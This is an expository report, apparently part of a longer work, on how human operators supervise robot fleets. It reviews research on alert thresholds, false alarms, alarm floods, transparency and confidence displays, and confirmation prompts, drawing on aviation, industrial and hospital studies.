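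| Normal cases in which the alert sounds | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83 | 999 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 100 | 37% |

Lowering the threshold from the 1 percent setting to the 5 percent setting catches 12 more failures and adds about 4,000 false alarms. If the operator needs 10 seconds to dismiss each false alarm, that is nearly an hour of work for every extra failure caught. The time is well spent if the failure could injure someone, but not if it would delay a parcel. This estimate holds only if the operator treats the 5,000th alert as carefully as the first.

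Even trained people struggle to work out what share of alerts is real. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) describes a 1998 study in which Hoffrage and Gigerenzer asked 48 physicians what a positive test result implied. The physicians answered correctly in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities, and in 46 percent when given numbers of patients. A company would therefore do better to tell its operators that about 19 alerts in 1,000 are real than that the alert is "95 percent accurate".

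### When the alert sounds and when it is silent

Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alert: compliance, which means responding when it sounds, and reliance, which means attending to other work while it is silent. False alarms should reduce compliance, because operators learn that an alert often means nothing. Missed failures should reduce reliance, because silence no longer means that all is well.

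*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes a laboratory experiment with 39 student pilots. Each pilot flew one simulated drone while searching the ground for camouflaged targets and watching gauges for system failures. Some pilots had no alert, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right only about 60 percent of the time. The imperfect alert gave mainly false alarms for some pilots and mainly missed failures for others. An eye tracker recorded where the pilots looked.

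| Measure | No alert | Perfect alert | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected while inspecting a target | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to respond to those failures | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time until the first look at the gauges | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges in quiet periods | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |

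Pilots who had learned to expect false alarms took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real. Pilots who expected the alert to miss failures looked as quickly as those with a perfect alert. But they watched the gauges more while the alert was silent, which left less attention for the search.

When pilots were busy, both imperfect alerts led them to detect fewer failures than pilots with no alert. In quiet periods, every group detected every failure, and even the imperfect alerts shortened response times from about seven seconds to three. The detection percentages are based on only a few failures per pilot, so the size of this drop in detection is uncertain.

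*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested false alarms and misses separately. In the laboratory, 32 students kept a drifting marker on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One version of the alert sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. Another gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both were right 60 percent of the time, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

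When the alert correctly sounded, students with the miss-prone version responded in 0.37 seconds and those with the false-alarm-prone version in 1.69 seconds. Students without an alert took 0.91 seconds to notice the same failures. The false-alarm-prone group was also less accurate than the no-alert group at telling failures from normal readings, while the miss-prone group was about as accurate as the no-alert group.

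False alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. While the alert was silent, students in the false-alarm group tracked the marker worse than those with a perfect alert, apparently because they were watching the gauge even though their alert never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system. They also suggest that the alert simply interrupted the students, since it sounded in 72 of the 80 trials.

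Students with the miss-prone alert caught 95 percent of the failures it missed. In the 1993 experiment on complacency, most participants whose automation had constant reliability overlooked most of its misses. But the students knew that their alert missed failures, and it missed four out of five, so they had more reason to keep watching than an operator whose alert has missed nothing for months.

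False alarms are not always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, had student pilots watch for air-traffic conflicts while doing a tracking task. According to Schuler, the pilots did better with four false alarms for every miss than with equal numbers of each. The student experiment also counted missed failures and false reports equally when measuring accuracy, although in a fleet a missed collision can do far more harm than an unnecessary look at a camera.

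Schuler pooled published experiments in which people did a second task alongside the one with the alert. People complied with alerts more often when a larger share of them was real, and relied on silence more often when it was more often right. In the example of 100,000 cases, the alert is silent 94,910 times, and that silence is wrong 5 times. An operator with that alert would learn that silence almost always means there is no failure and that most alerts are false. Both are true, but the operator would tend to miss the 5 failures without an alert and respond slowly to the 95 with one.

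Making alerts easy to check can keep operators from ignoring some of them. Schuler describes four laboratory experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in a simulated chemical plant. When few alarms were real and participants could not verify them, they ignored many. They ignored far fewer when they had access to the underlying data, even when checking it took more effort. When the researchers made the participants' other task harder, they went back to ignoring alarms. In a robot fleet, each alert could open the robot's camera view, but the operator would still need time to look.

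### When is an alert worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon (2007) estimated the reliability below which an aid does more harm than good. They collected 35 comparisons from earlier experiments, each between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid significantly improved or worsened performance, then fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at 70 percent reliability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77 percent.

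Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and measured how large each effect was, not just whether it was statistically significant. They estimated the crossing point at 65 percent, with an interval from 39 to 72 percent. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group, including the student experiment described above. Without those two studies, the data would show no crossing point.

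The threshold is even less useful for fleets because the researchers define reliability as the share of all cases, normal and abnormal, in which the aid is right. By that measure, the alert in the 100,000-case example is 95 percent reliable, although 98 percent of its alarms are false. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, an alert that never sounds is 99.9 percent reliable.

Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their threshold to software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software passed if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no alert, and failed if they counted none. They considered the share of alerts that are real a more meaningful measure for controllers. In the 12 studies, however, that share was not clearly related to whether the aid helped.

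Wickens and Colcombe note that people may go on depending on an aid after its reliability has fallen below about 75 percent, even when they would do better to ignore it. A poor alert may therefore leave operators worse off than no alert, although in principle they could ignore it. This research doesn't establish a safe level of reliability for a fleet company to adopt, so the company would have to compare how many failures its own operators catch with and without the alert, including during busy periods.

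### Alerts about several robots

The experiments with gauges involved only one machine or display. RoboLeader, a software agent also used in experiments on explanations, coordinates several robots and recommends changes to their plans. Chen, Barnes and Kenny tested it in a military simulation with four ground robots (*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*). Its recommendations were right 60 or 90 percent of the time, and its errors were either false alarms or misses. Participants also looked for targets in more and less cluttered scenes, answered messages and monitored gauges.

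The kind of error affected the tasks that required looking around the screen: finding targets, editing the robots' routes and keeping track of the situation. Participants with better spatial ability were better at finding targets and editing routes. Those who rated themselves good at controlling their attention did better mainly at the secondary tasks, which involved messages and gauges. The same alert may therefore leave some operators with much more spare capacity than others. A company that tests an alert only on its best operators could overestimate how well it works.

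In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested warnings with fleets of three and six simulated robots at Aalborg University. The robots followed planned paths on a map. Every five seconds, one began to stray, and six seconds later it either corrected itself or stopped completely. Before then, the 21 participants in the analysis, mostly students, could steer it back. In half the sessions, a list beside the map also marked each straying robot with an orange warning.

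With six robots, the warnings reduced the median number of complete stops from two to zero and shortened reactions to a straying robot by about two seconds on average. With three robots, they shortened reactions by about one second and made no clear difference to the number of stops. The researchers kept the number of problems the same in both cases, but participants with six robots had more places to look for them, and the warnings reduced that search.

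When warnings were available, more than half of the participants used the map mainly to steer robots back and stopped watching it for problems. One participant reported losing sight of the other robots while dealing with a warning. This did no harm in the experiment because the warnings never failed. In a working fleet, an operator who watches only the warning list would not notice a robot that strayed without triggering a warning. Bahodi and colleagues suggest showing warnings on the map itself, which would at least keep the operator looking at the robots, but they did not test this design. Each session also lasted only two and a half minutes.

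### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a burst of alerts that arrive faster than operators can handle them. One occurred at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. An electrical storm disturbed the plant in the morning, and the operators spent about five hours trying to stabilise it. A shut valve, which the control system showed as open, caused liquid to build up until it overflowed into the pipes that carry waste gas to the flare. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, causing minor injuries to 26 people.

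*The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a 1997 report by the UK's Health and Safety Executive, found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The alarms were poorly prioritised, and the screens did not give the operators an overview of the process. Few of the alarms were false, because much of the plant really was outside its normal limits, but they were useless because nobody could read them fast enough to find the one that mattered.

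Two industrial guides set target alarm rates: Publication 191, first issued in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, and the American standard ISA-18.2, issued in 2009. Both treat an average of about one alarm per operator every 10 minutes as acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. These figures rest largely on industrial experience and do not predict how many failures an operator will miss at a given rate.

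A fleet can exceed these limits on an ordinary day. Suppose one operator supervises 20 robots, and software assesses each robot once a minute with the alert from the first example. The software makes 1,200 assessments an hour and produces about 61 alerts, or about 10 every 10 minutes. To produce only one every 10 minutes, the alert would have to sound in no more than about 0.4 percent of normal cases, instead of 5 percent. Adding robots increases the number of alerts, even if each robot's alert is as accurate as before.

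In a fleet, as at Milford Haven, a single cause can set off a flood of alerts. The power cut in San Francisco similarly produced a backlog of requests from Waymo's cars, although those were questions for agents to answer, not alarms.

### Grading, grouping and ranking

A graded alert shows how likely or how serious a problem is, instead of only sounding or staying silent. In the threshold example, a red alert could mark the cases above the highest threshold, and an orange alert the cases between the lowest and the highest. There would be 158 red alerts, 58 of them for real failures, and about 4,930 orange alerts, 37 of them for real failures. An operator who would otherwise have ignored every alert could catch 58 failures by answering only the red ones. But an operator who had been answering every alert might start to neglect the orange ones, and would then miss 37 failures they would have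 caught with a simple alert.

The laboratory evidence for graded alerts is modest. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment in which Sorkin and colleagues gave six students either a simple alert or one with four levels. The four levels helped only when the students' other task was difficult. Fletcher and colleagues (2017) tested a graded visual alert for finding enemy submarines on a simulated radar screen. The alert changed how readily people reported a submarine but did not improve their ability to tell submarines from other objects, so any reduction in misses would come with more false reports, and vice versa.

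Porat and colleagues tried a two-step fault display in the first of their drone simulator studies. Each reading turned orange when it was 5 percent outside its normal range for that stage of the flight, and red when it indicated a fault. With the redesigned interface, operators noticed most faults within seconds, and the time needed to check one drone fell by more than half, to two minutes. But the redesign also added a screen that showed all the drones together, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the colours. The same five people also used every version in the same order, so practice may explain some of the gain.

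The colours showed which reading was abnormal but not why, so operators took as long as before to find the source of a fault. Only graphs of the readings over time reduced this delay, to less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases.

Porat and colleagues then grouped 12 readings per drone into four categories, such as engine and communication, each with its own symbol. A later version showed just one symbol per drone, on the map. These summaries saved space, and operators detected faults about as quickly with them as with the full list. The one-symbol version also added an alert for drones that left their route. Operators took five seconds to notice such a drone, down from three minutes. The researchers did not report what share of faults operators missed with any of these displays.

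Grouping can also combine alerts from different machines. During a power cut, an operator could receive one message that 40 cars have stopped at dark traffic lights, instead of 40 separate ones. But the grouped message could hide a car that has stopped for another reason, such as a collision. Software that groups alerts by cause should therefore keep any vehicle with an additional fault out of the group.

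After the Nogales crash, the NTSB recommended a display that ranks alerts by urgency, with the most serious first. The recommendation is sensible, but it comes from analysing an accident, and the NTSB did not measure whether ranking reduces misses.

Ranking alerts helps only if few of them get the highest priority. The industrial guidance suggests giving about 5 percent of alarms the highest priority, 15 percent a middle one and 80 percent the lowest. With those proportions, the two operators at Milford Haven would have faced about 14 top-priority alarms in 11 minutes. That is far fewer than the full 275, but it still counts as a flood if one person has to handle them all. The software must also judge urgency correctly. If it ranks a robot stuck on a railway crossing as a routine delay, the operator may not reach that alert in time.

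## Does showing the robot's reasoning and uncertainty improve checking?

A well-ranked alert directs the operator to the right robot, but the operator must still judge any action the robot proposes, perhaps from a one-line message and a map. Transparency means showing what an automated system is doing, why, and how certain it is. Designers hope it will help people accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

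### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, divides this information into three levels adapted from an established theory of situation awareness.

Suppose a delivery robot on Mill Street proposes a detour through Park Lane. The table shows what each level would add to the operator's screen.

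| Level | Question it answers | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the robot doing? | Robot 12 is on its way to 8 Elm Road and proposes to turn into Park Lane |
| 2 | Why? | A barrier 40 metres ahead blocks the pavement, and Park Lane is the only other route wide enough |
| 3 | What is likely to happen, and how certain is that? | Arrival in 14 minutes instead of 9; 70 percent certainty that the barrier blocks the whole pavement |

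With only level 1, an operator who wants to check the proposal has to assess the situation without knowing the robot's reasons. Level 2 narrows the check to one question, which the operator may be able to answer in seconds using the front camera. Level 3 helps the operator decide whether to look. If the 70 percent certainty is accurate, there is a 30 percent chance that the five-minute detour is unnecessary, so checking the camera would save an average of 90 seconds of the robot's time. At 99 percent certainty, it would save an average of 3 seconds, and the operator could reasonably approve the detour unchecked.

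Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If a system is unreliable, showing more about it should make people trust it less. A good display therefore has to raise both the share of good proposals that operators accept and the share of bad ones that they reject. If a display led operators to approve everything, they would accept every good proposal but catch no errors.

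Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, rather than all three levels. That would leave less to read, but in the example it would remove the mention of the barrier, which tells the operator where to look.

### Choosing plans for several vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested the three levels of transparency in a laboratory with people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Every participant did eight missions at each level, so differences between people cannot explain the results.

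*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, describes three versions of the display. The basic version showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and coverage of each vehicle, as text and as a diagram with wedges of different sizes. The most transparent version also marked uncertainty, for instance with a semi-transparent vehicle icon and a note that fog might affect speed.

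The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because it did not account for outside information such as intelligence reports. Participants received some of that information in messages before each mission, so they could catch the errors by comparing the messages with the plan.

With the basic display, participants accepted about 76 percent of the correct recommendations. This rose to 87 percent when the display gave reasons and 89 percent when it also showed uncertainty, but the last two figures did not differ reliably. Mercado and colleagues report that overall performance rose with transparency. Since showing uncertainty hardly changed how often participants accepted correct recommendations, any further gain in performance must have come from rejecting more of the incorrect ones.

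Workload and response time did not increase with transparency, which is encouraging for a control room where other robots are waiting. But the agent was wrong far more often than a working robot is likely to be, so the participants had more reason to read its explanations than most operators do.

### RoboLeader and the age of a report

More information did not always lead to better checking in the Army's experiments with RoboLeader, the software agent also used to test false alarms and misses. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering messages. RoboLeader suggested a route change 18 times, and 6 suggestions were wrong. Icons on the map marked possible hazards, and a commander sent messages reporting whether each hazard was still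 there.

Each participant saw one of three kinds of suggestion. The shortest contained only RoboLeader's recommendation to change path. Another added the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The longest also gave the age of the report behind that reason, such as one hour or four hours.

| Content of the suggestion | Wrong suggestions accepted, on average (of 6) | People who accepted none (of 20) |
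|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 2 |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 9 |
| Recommendation, reason and age of report | 2.65 | 6 |

Giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by about two thirds, but adding the age of the report reversed most of that gain. Wright and colleagues attribute the reversal to ambiguity and too much information. Ambiguity seems the better explanation, because the addition was only a few words long. If RoboLeader's message gives "dense fog" as the reason and the commander has written that the fog has cleared, the conflict is plain. If the message also includes the fog report's age, one hour, the participant has to remember when the commander wrote and decide which source is newer.

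The instructions may also have made accepting the detour seem sensible, because the researchers told participants that the proposed route was at least as safe as the original. Participants who could not tell whether the fog had cleared therefore had a good reason to accept, yet the researchers counted this as complacency. This doesn't undermine the comparison between the three groups, which all received the same instruction, but it makes the label "complacency" doubtful.

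Participants also had more time to think than many fleet operators would, because once they acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they decided. Even so, those who were shown the reason and accepted a wrong suggestion took about 6 seconds to do so, compared with 8 seconds in the other two groups. They may hardly have considered the reason before pressing the button.

In another laboratory experiment, Wright and colleagues also marked possible hazards on the alternative route. Explaining RoboLeader's choice then had little effect on how often participants wrongly accepted it. Perhaps they could now compare the two routes on the map and no longer needed the explanation. Showing the age of the report still seemed to do harm, since people who saw it decided faster and performed worse. Differences between individuals also mattered more than in the first experiment.

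Accepting fewer bad suggestions is a clear benefit only if people don't also start rejecting good ones. According to Bhaskara, giving the reason produced only a marginal improvement in one of the convoy experiments when good and bad suggestions were counted together.

Despite these results, companies should show the age of their data, because a remote agent who sees a four-second-old picture of a school bus needs to know that it is old. But the display should also make the consequence clear, for example by showing which of two conflicting reports is newer, so that the operator does not have to work it out.

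### How consistent are the results?

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest review of the evidence. It covers 17 peer-reviewed experiments from 2000 to early 2021 that met its selection criteria, more than half of them in military settings. The results depended on the participants' task.

| Task | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
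|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding to proposals | 6 | Accuracy better or unchanged; response times mixed | Unchanged | Measured once, with conflicting results |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Better in most studies, worse in one experiment | Mostly lower or unchanged | Better or unchanged |
| Monitoring only | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

The evidence that showing a robot's reasoning and uncertainty improves checking is strongest for remote agents who respond to a robot's proposals. Several of the six studies found that people accepted good proposals and rejected bad ones more often when the display showed more about the system that made them. The evidence is much weaker for fleet managers watching robots that have proposed nothing, because most monitoring studies gave participants no way to intervene.

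Extra information added less workload than Chen and colleagues had expected when they proposed their model. Only two of the studies in the review found that it increased workload at all. Operators have to read the robot's reason, but they no longer have to work it out themselves, and the effort saved may roughly offset the effort of reading.

Transparency improved situation awareness in some studies and did not change it in others, even when the experiments were similar. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction*, found that transparency helped people calibrate their trust in a robot but did not improve their awareness. Bhaskara describes a 2016 laboratory study by some of the same researchers in which awareness improved when the display gave reasons and predicted outcomes, but not when it added uncertainty.

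Showing uncertainty has had the least consistent effects. In Mercado and colleagues' study, people trusted the agent more and found the interface easier to use when it showed uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers and colleagues, 2016) used a similar task and found that usability appeared to fall while performance rose. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found no further increase in trust. A company that chose its display based on operators' preferences could therefore reject the version that helped them perform best.

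In one set of experiments in the review, Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulated control room, on tasks close to their own work. When the screens showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it controlled, and a voice also reported its actions, operators responded faster, detected more problems and reported less workload. In a later experiment, where an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities, operators detected fewer problems and verified less of the information. The separate displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant, but the agent was different too, so the cause is uncertain. A fleet display that explains one robot's reasoning in a separate window could similarly draw the operator's attention away from the other robots.

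van de Merwe and colleagues found no study in which transparency made decisions about proposals less accurate. That is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because they excluded technical reports, including the Army report in which the age of the data made checking worse. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, and some had as few as ten participants. The studies also added information step by step, so they can't show whether uncertainty would help without the reasons, or whether a shorter display would work equally well.

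### Confidence that changes from case to case

An operator cannot tell from a robot's overall record which of today's proposals is wrong. A confidence display is meant to help by showing how certain the software is about each one.

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested the idea with 30 flying instructors in a motion simulator. Each instructor flew 28 approaches with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and recommended how to respond. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw a continuously updated display of its confidence.

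Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it was not working, and were better at judging the aid's accuracy. The display seems to have helped them treat the advice as provisional. A fleet operator might likewise approve a detour and then stop the robot if its confidence fell on the way, provided the operator was still watching.

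A more recent laboratory study found no overall benefit from showing people how confident the automation was. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants accepted or rejected advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. Some also saw whether the automation was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When confidence was lower, these participants rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice, and they took longer. By contrast, showing more of the underlying information about the vehicles made people both more accurate and faster.

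The results may differ because pilots have few ways to check an icing aid directly, so a change in its confidence gives them useful information, whereas participants choosing a vehicle could compare the options themselves. If so, a confidence figure is most useful when the operator cannot see the evidence, but that is also when the operator is least able to notice that the figure is wrong.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

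Confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often the proposals are right, so that about 95 percent of the proposals marked 95 percent are correct. Suppose a fleet's software marks 800 of 1,000 proposals as 95 percent certain and the other 200 as 60 percent certain. The operator checks only the 200 and finds every error among them. If the figures are calibrated, there are 40 errors among the 800 and 80 among the 200. The operator therefore catches 80 of the 120 errors, or 67 percent, by checking a fifth of the proposals.

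Now suppose the software is overconfident, and only 85 percent of the proposals it marks as 95 percent likely to be right are right. The 800 unchecked proposals then contain 120 errors instead of 40. The operator does the same work and still finds 80 errors, so the operator cannot tell from the screen that the number of missed errors has tripled.

Even this display is better than none. The operator catches 40 percent of all errors, twice as many as by checking 200 proposals at random, because low-confidence proposals are more likely to be wrong. If errors were equally common among the other proposals, the operator would catch only 20 percent. A company therefore needs to test whether low-confidence proposals fail more often, as well as whether the confidence percentages are accurate.

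If the software's confidence figures are too low and it marks almost every proposal as doubtful, operators will probably learn to ignore the figures, just as they ignore alerts that give too many false alarms.

The most dangerous case is a hazard that the software has not detected. The robot's confidence score does not account for a trench it has missed, so the display may show 99 percent for a route that crosses the trench. An operator who uses confidence to decide what to check will skip that proposal. Because operators who follow the display will rarely look at high-confidence proposals, a company would have to check a random sample of those proposals against the camera recordings to find such errors.

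### Evidence that allows a check

In the earlier example of a robotaxi that proposes a path through the left lane, one display might highlight the cones in the live camera picture and draw the path over it. Another might show a message that the left lane is open because the software has matched the scene to thousands of similar roadworks. Both give a reason, but only the camera picture lets the operator notice a worker standing in the lane.

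Information helps an operator check a proposal only if it tends to look different when the proposal is wrong. Suppose 90 percent of a robotaxi's proposals are right, and the written reason sounds convincing for 95 percent of the good proposals and 95 percent of the bad ones. A convincing reason then leaves the chance that the proposal is right at 90 percent, though the operator may well feel surer. Now suppose the camera picture appears to support 95 percent of good proposals but only 20 percent of bad ones. If the picture supports the proposal, the chance that the proposal is right rises to about 98 percent. If it does not, the chance falls to 36 percent, and the operator should refuse or look further.

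Explanations can persuade people without helping them to check. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of written reviews and answer law-school test questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right, but no more accurate than they were with the advice alone. These were online text tasks, not robot supervision, but an operator could similarly accept a bad path after reading a fluent reason for it.

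*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The RoboLeader results fit this argument. "Dense fog" was useful because participants could compare it with the commander's messages, and it added little once the map gave them more to compare. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' study also had information that the agent had not used. Neither experiment shows whether a reason helps an operator who has no independent evidence.

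People may also check less because a display explains more. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe a study in which airline pilots, acting as ground operators, chose emergency landing sites with help from a planning system. The pilots verified the proposed plans less when the system was more transparent. This could be reasonable if the display had already given them the information they needed, or automation bias if it had only reassured them. Counting checks cannot distinguish the two, so a test also has to include plans known to be wrong.

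Recent research on remote operators focuses more on what to display than on how the display affects errors. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships supervised from shore. They recommend showing on the chart how close another vessel will come and when, and linking each proposed manoeuvre to the collision-avoidance rule behind it.

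An operator can check a predicted closest approach against the other vessel's movement on radar. A citation of the collision rules is less helpful for checking if the software has misidentified the other vessel. A motor vessel must normally keep clear of a boat that is fishing with nets, but if the software mistakes that boat for a motor vessel, the display could cite the correct rule for two motor vessels and make a wrong manoeuvre look well founded. Showing a camera picture of the other vessel beside the rule would give the operator a chance to see the nets.

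Zhang and colleagues also propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts its explanations to avoid overload. Their review does not test this idea with operators. Such a display might show a busy operator less just when the robot's proposal needs careful checking. If the display has to leave something out, the RoboLeader and icing experiments suggest removing general reassurance first and keeping information the operator can act on, such as the relevant camera view or a sudden fall in the system's confidence.

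A camera view may be dark, delayed or pointed the wrong way, and an operator who sees no worker in a blurred picture has little evidence that none is there. Waymo's agents see live video beside a drawing of what the software has detected, so they can look for objects that appear in only one of them. This could reveal a missed detection, but only if the agent compares the two before answering.

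## Do confirmation steps stop wrong commands?

An operator who has checked a robot's proposal against the camera image can still press the wrong button, or press the intended button because of a mistaken belief. A confirmation step is an extra action someone must take before a command or answer takes effect. Its usefulness depends largely on whether it adds something the operator did not use the first time, such as another person's judgement or a sensor reading.

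### Five designs

Suppose delivery robots 14 and 41 are waiting at different crossings. An operator who means to send robot 14 across might select robot 41, which is a slip, or might select the right robot but wrongly believe the road is clear, which is a mistake. The table shows how five designs deal with these errors.

| Design | What happens before the robot crosses | Slip: the wrong robot | Mistake: a cyclist is coming |
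|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated question | The screen asks "Are you sure?" | Catches it if the operator rereads the robot's number | Rarely catches it, because the operator is sure |
| Re-entry of the target | The operator types the robot's number | Catches it unless the operator copies the number from the screen | Does not catch it |
| Independent second person | A colleague judges the scene without seeing the first answer | Catches it if the colleague knows which robot should go | Catches it unless the same picture misleads both people |
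| Machine cross-check | Software compares the command with the robot's task, map and sensors | Catches it if the command does not fit robot 41's task | Catches it if the sensors detect the cyclist |
| Delay with undo | The robot waits a few seconds, and the operator can cancel | Catches it if the operator notices which robot is about to go | Catches it only if the operator sees the cyclist in time |

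The prompt "Are you sure?" gives the operator no new information, so someone who believes the road is clear will truthfully answer yes. "Send robot 41 across Mill Street?" is better because the operator can compare it with what they intended, but it doesn't alert them to a cyclist they haven't seen.

A delay that lets the operator undo a command does little if the operator has already turned to another robot. The delay should apply only to commands that start a movement. A stop command has to work at once, because a mine truck at 40 km/h travels about 33 metres in three seconds. The operator should be able to undo the stop afterwards.

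### Confirming the target

Hospitals have measured wrong-target errors on a large scale. A doctor may enter an electronic order in the wrong patient's record, much as a fleet operator may send a command to the wrong robot. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, looked for orders that a clinician placed for one patient, quickly withdrew and then placed for another. Of 223 such events, 170 were wrong-patient orders. From this pattern, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009.

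Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Robot companies that rely on operators to report their own slips may be underestimating them just as badly. They could search their command logs for the same pattern. The hospital search allows ten minutes for the withdrawal and another ten for the new order, but a fleet would probably need a much shorter limit.

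Adelman and colleagues ran a randomised field trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. Compared with no check, the click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent and typing reduced them by about 40 percent.

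A person can click without reading, but has to think of a particular patient to type that patient's initials. This probably explains most of the difference. But the trial counted only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes, so it cannot show whether either check prevents unnoticed errors, which are more dangerous.

An emergency department in the Bronx later tried a similar check, in which clinicians typed the patient's initials and year of birth. According to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), the check reduced these near misses by 35 percent in a before-and-after comparison. It took 6.2 seconds on average, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system well.

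Agents would have time for a six-second check in only some control rooms. In the earlier example of 3,000 robotaxis and 70 agents, each answer takes 30 seconds and agents are busy 36 percent of the time. Adding the check to every answer raises that to 43 percent. If the number of requests doubles, agents are busy 71 percent of the time without the check and 86 percent with it, which is well above the 70 percent at which performance fell in several studies of operators.

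Some hospitals have reduced wrong-patient orders without using a confirmation prompt. Columbia University describes a field study in a 50-bed unit for newborns, where many patients had names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Jones". After the hospital added the mother's first name to the baby's, as in "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent.

Photographs may also help. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a 2020 field study of more than 2.5 million orders, found fewer wrong-patient orders when the record showed the patient's picture. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that the odds of these events in a children's hospital system were 40 percent lower with photographs. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so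 patients with photographs may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for.

A fleet could likewise give its robots distinct names and show the selected robot's camera view beside the command button. These changes take none of the operator's time, so it makes sense to try them before adding a prompt. The camera view would help less than a face does, because two crossings can look almost the same.

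### Getting used to prompts

People who see the same prompt all day may come to press "yes" out of habit, which is a form of capture error.

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) spent two years studying a prompt in five emergency departments that asked doctors to confirm the patient's identity and made them wait 2.5 seconds before continuing. Wrong-patient orders initially fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 according to NEJM Journal Watch. After two years, the rate was still 24.8 percent lower than before the prompt, although other changes in the departments could have affected this later figure.

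The prompt took a lot of time for each error it prevented. Doctors spent 4.2 seconds on it on average, which added about 2.1 minutes to each shift. Green and colleagues calculated that it took 1.5 hours of doctors' time to prevent one wrong-patient order. That is nearly 1,300 prompts, or about 43 shifts for a typical doctor. That time may well be worthwhile if the error could give someone the wrong drug, but probably not if it would send a parcel robot to the wrong kerb.

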